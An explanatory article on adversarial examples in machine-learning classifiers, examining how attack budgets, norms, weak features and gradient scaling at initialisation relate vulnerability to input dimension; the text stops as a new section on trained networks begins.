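# Adversarial vulnerability and the number of input features

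## Adversarial examples, input dimension and how perturbations are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a neural network may correctly label a picture of a panda, but label it as another animal after someone adds a faint pattern, even though a person sees no difference. Very simple models have the same weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed it partly to the large number of values a model takes as input, and many researchers have since argued that attacks get easier as that number grows. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "easier" means.

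### Inputs, classifiers and gradients

A model of this kind receives a list of d numbers, called features, and d is its input dimension. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale scans of 28×28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, so d = 3,072. For a colour photograph at 224×224 pixels, a common size for the large ImageNet collection, d = 150,528. A loan application might have a few dozen features, such as income, existing debt and years at the current address. Each list is a single point in a space with d axes, and distance in that space follows the same formula as distance on paper, with more terms.

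A classifier assigns a class to every point. With two classes, it usually computes a score and chooses the class by the score's sign, for example approving a loan when the score is positive. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. The score's gradient is a vector whose entries give how fast the score changes as each feature increases.

If the score is linear (a sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight), the shortest distance from an input to the boundary is |score| divided by the length of the gradient. An applicant with a score of 2, under a model whose gradient has length 4, is half a unit from refusal. Doubling the gradient's length would halve that distance. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, extend this formula to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network that is linear within each of many small regions. The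 extension applies when the boundary is close enough to fall in the same region as the input.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Petersen and Zech use a strict definition based on a "ground truth", the label a human would give to any input, including nonsense. A changed input is an adversarial example if it lies within the allowed distance of the original, both have the same true and meaningful label, and the model classifies the original correctly but the changed version incorrectly.

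Theorems often use looser definitions of an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted these definitions by what each compares with the model's answer on the changed input. The definitions give different results for an MNIST "3" in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Changing only 20 pixels makes the image look like a "5" to humans. Some models still label it "3", although a better model would switch to "5".

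| Definition | An attack succeeds if the answer on the changed input differs from | Model outputs "3" | Model outputs "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | the model's answer on the original | no | yes |
| Error region | the true label of the changed input | yes | no |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original | no | yes |

So the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions both count the correct answer, "5", as a failure. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but may have many under the other two. The meaning of a theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable therefore depends on which definition it uses, since an error-region theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

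The definitions can also give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied yes/no features set by coin tosses, with rules that return "yes" only if every feature on some list is "yes". Suppose the learned rule has 100 features on its list and the true rule only five. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 features, on average, to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust. Yet at most six flips are needed to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong, because turning on the true rule's five features makes the right answer "yes" while the learned rule still returns "no". For this reason, they recommend the error-region definition as the default.

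These definitions are equivalent when the model classifies the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, which covers most experiments on photographs. They fail when large changes are allowed. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test digits, to keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered digits by hand until people read them as other digits, and the model then agreed with the people 12% of the time. The guarantee was valid, but it was for keeping the original label even when the true label had changed.

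### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

To find an adversarial example an attacker usually follows a gradient, this time the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack moves every feature up or down, whichever raises the loss, by the same amount ε. This is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any feature. In one demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave an ImageNet photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends the attack to many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and returning to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning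 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It depends on which attacks were tried, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept about 64% accuracy when the attacker had no access to it, and 46% when the attacker could use its gradients. Some experimenters instead report the attack success rate, counted only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy and a 50% attack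 success rate has 45% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training is the standard defence: attack the training inputs, then train on the results. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations,

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, δ for the attacker's change and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. FGSM first made this cheap enough to be practical. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM-attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise, with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel by chance, left the error at 86.2%. What hurts a model is the choice of direction, and random noise almost never hits on it.

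### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Input dimension is the number of features a model receives, while intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which real data varies. Intrinsic dimension is usually far smaller, because nearly every possible grid of pixel values is meaningless static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from distances between neighbouring images. If points fill m dimensions evenly, doubling the radius around one of them multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^m, so m can be estimated from how quickly that number grows with the radius. On artificial images from a generator with ten free settings, the method gave estimates close to ten. For real datasets, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 features.

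These estimates are rough. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 97 for MNIST, using an estimator based on diffusion models (a type of image generator), and about 30 after shrinking the digits to 12×12. The estimate therefore depends on the method and can also change with image size. Even so, 97 is far below the input dimension of 784. The codimension, which is the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, is the number of directions that the data does not use. For photographs, that is almost all of them.

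High input dimension does not by itself make ordinary learning harder. Pope and colleagues enlarged artificial images from 16 to 256 pixels per side while keeping the number of free settings used to generate them at 128. The number of training images a network needed to reach a given test error hardly changed. Whether enlarging the images makes the network easier to attack is a separate question.

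An attacker may be able to change only some of a model's input features. Someone with an image file can alter every pixel, while someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can alter only a patch. A loan applicant can move money between accounts or close a credit card but cannot change their date of birth. If the applicant controls five of a model's 40 features, they can perturb the input along only five dimensions, regardless of the total.

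The number of parameters is a property of the model, not of its input. An attack changes the input and leaves the parameters as training set them. The number of parameters tends to rise with the number of input features, so the two can be confused. A neuron connected to the whole input has one weight per feature plus a bias, so it needs 3,073 parameters for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a photograph at 224×224. Enlarging the images in an experiment may therefore enlarge the model unintentionally. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, avoided this by stretching CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side and giving every network the same number of parameters.

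### Comparing attacks on inputs of different sizes

Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one feature. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. The ℓ0 size is the number of features changed. Mean squared error (MSE), common in image processing, is the squared ℓ2 size divided by the number of features d, which gives the average squared change per feature.

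A perturbation can be very small by one measure and very large by another. Changing one value in a 224×224 photograph from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ0 size of 1, about as small as an attack can be, but an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. The MSE is below 0.00001.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a practical reason for choosing ℓ∞. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change that stays below that precision at every pixel. The argument concerns each feature separately and holds at any d. An ℓ2 budget needs adjusting. If all d features move by ε, the squares add up to d·ε² and the length is ε·√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the general rule as

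ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

where ε_p is the budget in the ℓp norm, the family to which ℓ2 (p = 2) and ℓ∞ both belong.

If every pixel value changes by 8/255, or about 0.031, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.031 times the square root of the number of values. That square root is about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a 224×224 photograph, so the lengths are about 1.7 and 12.2. The two attacks can nonetheless look identical. Copying each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image into a 7×7 block enlarges it from 32×32 to 224×224, and the attacker's pattern can be enlarged the same way. The picture and the pattern look the same as before, but the pattern's ℓ2 length is seven times as great and the number of changed features 49 times as great. The image's own length also grows sevenfold, so the ratio of signal to noise is unchanged, which is why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest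 that the rule might track a constant threshold of human perception.

An experimenter who forgets the rule and keeps the ℓ2 budget fixed will give the attacker much less room per feature on larger inputs:

| Input | d | ℓ2 length if every feature moves by 8/255 | Change per feature if the ℓ2 length stays at 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application, columns scaled from 0 to 1 | 30 | 0.17 | 81/255 |
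| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.88 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| 224×224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 12.2 | 1.1/255 |

The rule rests on an analogy with enlarging a picture, so it should not be relied on too heavily for other kinds of data. A new column in a loan table adds a new fact about the applicant, whereas extra pixels sample the same picture more finely. Even for pictures, no ℓp norm matches human vision well. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a change of ℓ2 norm 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original, the goldfinch was still plainly visible.

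Larger inputs can be easier to attack when the perturbation is measured per feature but harder when it is measured by total length. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the same photographs at several resolutions, trained separate networks for each, and looked for the smallest MSE at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 30 classes of food, that MSE fell from 0.000316 at 64×64 pixels to 0.0000568 at 400×400. The typical change per pixel value therefore shrank from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255. But the total ℓ2 length, which is the square root of MSE × d, rose from about 2.0 to 5.2.

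Total length falls only if the MSE falls by a larger factor than d rises. In the food experiment, d rose 39-fold and the MSE fell less than sixfold. The same study also tested networks on identifying which image generator had produced a picture. On that task, the MSE for an adversarially trained MobileNet (a smaller network) fell more than 300-fold, and the total length fell from about 0.9 to 0.3. This is a much stronger kind of vulnerability, but not every network showed it on that task.

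The usual claim is that as the number of input features d grows, a smaller change to each feature is enough to fool the model. Researchers usually test this on images because they can vary the resolution while keeping the content the same. They disagree about what would cause such an effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers, whose gradients they find badly scaled for large inputs. Other theorists attribute it to how the data spreads through the input space, or to the geometry of high-dimensional space itself, which would leave even a very good classifier vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks and concluded that it is still unclear which explanation is right.

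## The linear argument that many small changes add up

The oldest argument linking vulnerability to the number of features concerns linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that even a weighted sum is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough terms. They were responding to the view that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

### The sum over features

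Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear score and may change each feature by at most ε. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every feature then pushes the score the same way, by ε times the size of its weight. With d features and a mean weight size of m, the score shifts by

ε · m · d

The shift grows in proportion to d, while the largest change to any one feature stays at ε. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is about 0.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 150 for the 150,528 values of a 224×224 photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to steganography, the hiding of a message inside a picture, because a linear model responds to signals that line up with its weights even when other signals in the input are much stronger.

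Random noise of the same size does far less. If each feature goes up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only ε·m·√d when the weights are equal in size. The chosen pattern is therefore √d times as effective as noise, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for the photograph. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a similar gap for a linear classifier with 2,500 features, which tolerated random noise at least 15 times as long as the shortest adversarial change. The cancellation also explains why training on random noise did so little for Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network.

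For a given input, the smallest ε that reaches the decision boundary is |score| divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. In their textbook version, Petersen and Zech use twice that ε, which moves the input to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

With a linear score and two classes, FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of ε = 0.25, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A softmax classifier, the equivalent for all ten digits, had an error rate of 99.9% at the same budget, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

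A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The results showed that a model doesn't have to be deep or complicated to be vulnerable. They could not show that the number of features was responsible, because all of these models had 784 input features.

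### Whether the score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument accounts for growth in the attacker's shift but not in the original score. Both are sums of d terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as d rises, both sums grow in proportion to d and their ratio stays constant. An attack succeeds when the shift exceeds the score, so a larger shift doesn't help the attacker if the score has grown by the same factor.

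The textbook version of this argument has the same gap. Petersen and Zech show that, for randomly drawn weights, the change needed per feature is small compared with the Euclidean length of the whole input. They conclude that the change is probably small in high dimensions if that length is moderate. But an image's length grows as √d, which makes their bound about 1.25 times the typical pixel value at any d. The bound therefore doesn't show that larger images are easier to attack.

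Tanay and Griffin tested the point on the same 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation, added a little random noise to both sets, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over the 784 and 40,000 pixels, each is a change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack looked just as conspicuous on the large digits even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

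Their other experiment used artificial 100×100 images. In both classes the left half was random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Moving an image with a black right half along the gradient turns that half grey at the decision boundary and then white. A person would also say that the class had changed, so this model has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 features.

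Tanay and Griffin also doubted that attacks on linear digit classifiers are the same phenomenon as attacks on deep networks. The pattern that fools the digit classifier is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the one that fooled GoogLeNet on ImageNet is invisible and resembles static. Image size could not account for the difference, they argued, since enlarging the digits had not made the pattern any fainter. (Their own explanation is that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data, along directions in which the data barely varies.)

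The objection refutes the claim that linearity and a large d are enough for adversarial vulnerability. It doesn't settle whether d ever matters, because interpolation raises d while adding almost no information about the digit.

### Many weak features

A simplified version of a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows when each side is right. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and each of d features gives independent, noisy evidence about the class. Each feature has mean +μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier adds up the features and predicts the sign of the total.

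For an input from class +1, the total has mean d·μ and standard deviation √d·σ. The signal grows faster than the noise, so the classifier is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(√d · μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An attacker who lowers every feature by ε replaces μ with μ − ε:

accuracy under attack = Φ(√d · (μ − ε)/σ)

At ε = μ the classifier does no better than chance, and at ε = 2μ its error rate equals its original accuracy. The budget the attacker needs therefore depends on μ, the strength of a single feature, and on d only if μ changes with d.

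With σ = 1, an accuracy of 99% requires √d·μ = 2.33, so to keep accuracy at 99% as features are added, each feature must be weaker. If each feature instead keeps the strength it had at d = 100, accuracy rises as features are added.

| d | ε that brings accuracy to chance, if accuracy is held at 99% | ℓ2 length of that change | Accuracy if each feature keeps strength 0.233 | ε that then brings accuracy to chance |
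|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 | 2.33 | 99% | 0.233 |
| 10,000 | 0.0233 | 2.33 | almost 100% | 0.233 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0023 | 2.33 | almost 100% | 0.233 |

When accuracy is held at 99%, multiplying the number of features by 100 divides the necessary ε by 10. With a million features, changing each by about a four-hundredth of its noise is enough. Random changes of that size would leave the accuracy at 99%. The ℓ2 length of the attack stays at 2.33, so larger inputs are more vulnerable only when the attack is measured by the change per feature.

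When each feature keeps its strength, ε does not fall as features are added, and the extra features help against weaker attacks. At ε = 0.2, just under the strength of a feature, the classifier is right 63% of the time with 100 features and 99.9% of the time with 10,000.

Copying features changes neither the accuracy nor the ε an attacker needs. If each of 100 independent features appears 100 times, d is 10,000, but copies of a feature share the same noise, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. Accuracy remains 99% and the attacker still needs an ε of 0.233. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are close to this case. Their half-noise images are an extreme version of strong features, because any single pixel on the right is enough to identify the class, and the attacker has to change each of those pixels by half the brightness range.

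The linear argument therefore depends on the model's accuracy coming from many weak, separate features. Linearity means that the effects of small changes to the features add up, and a large d allows high accuracy even when every feature is weak. The example with 2,500 features in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* assumes this by setting the class signal in each feature to 0.1/√d.

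A more sophisticated model would not necessarily avoid this vulnerability. The full version of Tsipras and colleagues' example adds one strong feature, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The weak features together are more accurate than that, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies on them. With 10,000 weak features of strength 0.03 each, its accuracy is above 99%, but an attack with an ε of 0.06 reduces it to below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, at this ε, any classifier, linear or not, that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Unlimited training data does not remove this trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data's distribution. A linear model can instead ignore the weak features and use only the strong one, which gives 95% accuracy with or without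 an attack, for any ε below 1.

Adversarial training pushes a linear model towards that second solution. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression, training on the worst-case inputs is equivalent to subtracting ε·‖w‖₁ from the margin by which the model gets each example right. In the model above, a feature of strength μ with weight w adds |w|·μ to the average margin, and the worst-case change subtracts |w|·ε. Any feature weaker than ε therefore reduces the average margin, and the model should drop it.

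Tsipras and colleagues saw much the same on MNIST. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only faintly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a threshold of correlation. They also trained classifiers without adversarial training on only the better-correlated pixels, and these were robust. As they added more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is better evidence than the enlarged digits of what happens when a model gains new features, because the added pixels were weakly correlated with the label but weren't copies of existing pixels. However, it comes from one easy dataset, and the added pixels were weak because the experimenters started with the better-correlated ones.

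#### Choosing the scale of the features

How small a change counts as small depends on the scale of the features, and a careless choice can produce an effect of dimension out of nothing. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, studied linear models that predict a number. They showed that the worst squared error under a per-feature budget of ε is

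(|error without attack| + ε · ‖w‖₁)²

In one example, d noisy features all reflect the target, and the best model gives each a weight of 1/√d. As d grows, the ordinary error tends to zero, but ‖w‖₁ = √d grows without limit, so the error under attack does too.

But the example holds the length of the whole input constant, so a typical feature shrinks as 1/√d. As d increases, a fixed ε therefore becomes larger relative to the feature it alters. If every feature is rescaled to have the same spread at any d, the weights become 1/d, their sum stays at 1, and the error under attack stops growing. Each feature in this example is as informative at a large d as at a small one, so the example belongs with the right-hand columns of the table. Ribeiro and Schön warn that different scalings give quite different results.

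The effect of adding features also depends on the attack's norm. Under an ℓ2 attack, the Euclidean length of the weights replaces their sum in the formula, and in this example that length is 1 for every d. In another of their examples, adding features to a model that already had more features than training examples made it steadily worse against ℓ∞ attacks but steadily better against ℓ2 attacks.

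### How linear trained networks are

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Engineers choose ReLU and similar units because near-linear behaviour makes training easier, and they tune other units to stay in their near-linear range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later corrected the rate of growth from d to √d, because networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights.

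Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence was indirect. An attack derived from a linear approximation worked on deep networks, and different models tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers crafted adversarial digits against a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise-linear units) and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for an RBF network, which behaves much less linearly because its units respond only near particular points.

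Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested directly whether ReLU networks are linear along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. Their algorithm finds every border between linear regions that a line crosses. The FGSM lines crossed many, so the networks were not linear over that distance. In one set of normally trained networks, the median FGSM line passed through 36% more linear pieces per unit of distance than a line in a random direction, although for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line passed through no more.

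Many pieces with nearly the same slope would still form an approximately linear function, so they measured how much the gradient changed along the way. On average, it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. They concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

The measurements refute the idea that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece, and they show that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the gradient elsewhere on the line between them. The argument can still hold without exact linearity, which Sotoudeh and Thakur partly concede is a stronger assumption than it needs. An attack's effect depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the line, so the loss can keep rising even if the rest of the gradient changes completely. The measurements also do not affect the results for linear models or for weak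 features, since Tsipras and colleagues' bound holds for any classifier.

Another finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. This makes sense if the vulnerability comes from how steeply the score changes with the input, since a linear function with small weights is hard to attack.

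Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to test whether linearity causes these errors. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. The networks' confidence on attacked digits differed clearly with the penalty, but their accuracy did not, as the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly when the attack grew stronger. Li and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether linearity was the cause. Their test was also imperfect because weight decay shrinks a network's weights without making the network less linear.

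### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

In the weak-features model, an attack with ε = 2μ gives the attacked features exactly the distribution that the other class normally has. If those features are all there is to know about the input, the attacker has arguably turned it into a genuine member of the other class, and the classifier is right to change its answer. The strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' model avoids this problem if people judge the class by it, because the attack leaves it nearly intact. Without something like it, the classifier counts as vulnerable only under definitions that hold the original label fixed.

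Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, removed the ambiguity by allowing only changes that leave the true score exactly as it was. In their main setting the true rule is itself linear, with its own weights, and the trained model has slightly different ones. An attacker must move at right angles to the true weights, and can exploit only the part of the model's weights that has nothing to do with the truth. For an ℓ2 budget, a successful attack exists if and only if

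ε · ‖w⊥‖ ≥ |score|

where w⊥ is that unrelated part and the score is the model's. A model whose weights point in exactly the true direction has no such part, so no attack of this kind can succeed against it.

Such attacks can exist in low dimensions too. Petersen and Zech prove a similar theorem that holds in any number of dimensions: if the model's boundary is closer to an input than the true boundary is, a step that crosses only the model's boundary gives an adversarial example. d affects how small that step can be.

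Vilucchio and colleagues calculated this for independent, normally distributed features, scaled so that a typical input has length 1. The probability that an input can be attacked without changing its true score is

2Φ(ε · √d · √(1 − c²)) − 1

where c is the correlation between the model's weights and the true ones. For ε = 0.1, a tenth of the input's length, the formula gives:

| d | Inputs open to attack, c = 0.5 | Inputs open to attack, c = 0.99 |
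|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 4% |
| 100 | 61% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 34% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 84% |

At a fixed ε, the probability tends to 1 as d grows unless the model matches the truth perfectly, though a very good model needs a larger d to get there. Unlike in Ribeiro and Schön's example, the effect does not come from the choice of scale, because at any d, an ℓ2 change of a tenth of the input's length corresponds to a typical change of a tenth of each feature's spread.

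In the main setting of Vilucchio and colleagues, the true weights can take any value and the number of training examples is a fixed multiple of d, so even the best possible learning method gets the weights slightly wrong. More examples per feature bring the model closer to the true weights and make attacks rarer. If the true weights are sparse or restricted to a few possible values, a model can sometimes recover them exactly. Because Vilucchio and colleagues rule out any change to the true score, even one too small to alter the label, their figures are if anything too low for attacks that only have to preserve the label.

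The result rests on the same premise as the weak-features model: the features are independent, and when the true weights are spread over all d of them, each contributes a small part of the score. The distance from a typical input to the model's boundary is then at most about 1/√d of the input's length, so a fixed perturbation budget is enough to reach the boundary once d is large enough.

Vilucchio and colleagues also tried data that varies mostly along a few directions, with the true rule depending on the direction of greatest variation. The more concentrated the variation was, the fewer inputs could be attacked at a given d. Models were easier to attack when their misplaced weight lay along directions in which the data hardly varied than when it lay along directions in which the data varied a lot. Photographs are closer to this kind of data than to data with independent features, because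 neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

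## Why gradients grow with input size in standard networks

Accounting for how engineers set a network's starting weights corrects the linear argument's growth rate from d to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who derived this correction, reasoned that a sharper photograph should be easier to classify, so they looked for the fault in the networks rather than in the images.

### How much a small attack raises the loss

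For very small changes, the loss behaves like a linear score whose weights are the entries of the gradient. The attacker's best change raises it by about

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖\*

where ‖∇ₓL‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient, meaning the largest rise that a change of size 1 can produce. Its value depends on how the budget measures size. Take two features and a gradient of (3, −4). Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker raises the first feature by ε and lowers the second by ε, which adds 7ε to the loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along the gradient and adds 5ε. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker spends everything on the second feature and adds 4ε. In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The penalty ε·‖w‖₁ in the linear argument is the ℓ∞ case.

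Suppose a typical gradient entry has size g. The gradient's ℓq norm is then about g·d^(1/q). If the budget follows the rule that keeps the change per feature constant, ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p), the two powers of d multiply to d, and the loss rises by about

ε_∞ · g · d

in every ℓp norm. To keep large inputs as safe as small ones, a network's gradient entries must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

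### One neuron with many inputs

In standard networks, the gradient's individual components shrink more slowly than 1/d as the number of inputs d grows. A neuron with d inputs multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random with a variance of about 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. If each input has variance 1, the output has variance d × 1/d = 1, so the signal can pass through many layers without growing or fading.

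An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.01, a hundredth of each input's standard deviation, can shift the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For normally distributed weights, this is about 0.008√d. Random noise of the same size shifts the output by only about 0.01, regardless of d.

| Input | d | Shift in the output, in standard deviations | Share of outputs whose sign the attacker can reverse |
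|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 30 | 0.04 | 3% |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.22 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 224×224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

Smaller weights would not solve the problem. With weights of size 1/d, the attack would shift the output by about 0.008 at any d, but the output's standard deviation would fall to 1/√d, so the attacker could flip the sign of just as many outputs. The signal would also shrink at every layer, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note makes deep networks impossible to train.

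Weights of size 1/d give robustness when the inputs reinforce one another. A neuron that averages all the pixels has weights of exactly 1/d, and it gives a large output for a bright image, which an attacker can change by only ε. Random weights don't provide this robustness, even when the pixels are copies. Suppose each pixel appears 64 times, with 64 independent weights. In the ordinary output, the weights on the copies mostly cancel, and their sum is about the size of 8 typical weights. The attacker can push each copy in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, so the effects add up to about 51 typical weights. A trained linear classifier can avoid this by weighting the copies equally, which would explain why enlarging the digits made no difference to Tanay and Griffin's SVMs.

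### Why the architecture drops out

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds in deep ReLU networks. Their theorem covers fully connected layers and convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights slides across the image. It assumes that:

- the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, a scheme called He initialisation;
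- weights in different layers are independent, and any two weights entering the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path from input to output visits a layer twice;
- every input feature reaches the output through the same mix of neuron sizes. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional ones nearly do, except at the edges of the image.

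Under these assumptions, a typical gradient entry has size proportional to 1/√d, regardless of the network's depth or the width of its layers.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any ReLU on it is off. Because the weights are uncorrelated, the cross-terms average to zero when the sum is squared, leaving only the squares of the individual paths' contributions. Each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 1/(its number of inputs), which is the weight's variance, 2/(its number of inputs), times the one-half chance that the ReLU is on.

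For a CIFAR-10 image and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, 100 paths lead from each pixel to the output, and each adds 1/(3,072 × 100) to the average squared gradient entry, for a total of 1/3,072. With 1,000 hidden neurons there are ten times as many paths, but each adds a tenth as much, so the total is the same.

For networks of any shape, the argument uses a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one of each neuron's incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of taking a given path equals that path's contribution to the squared gradient. Every walk ends at an input, so the contributions of all paths add up to 1. By the symmetry assumption, each of the d inputs accounts for 1/d of this total, so the typical gradient entry has size 1/√d.

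The Euclidean length of the output's gradient is therefore about 1 at any d. If the change per feature stays fixed, the rise in the loss grows as √d in every norm:

| Norm of the attack | How the budget grows | Norm of the gradient that matters | How that norm grows | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | constant | ℓ1 | √d | √d |
| ℓ2 | √d | ℓ2 | constant | √d |
| ℓ1 | d | ℓ∞ | 1/√d | √d |

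### What happens after training

Training changes the weights, and the assumptions about them no longer hold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested whether the prediction survives.

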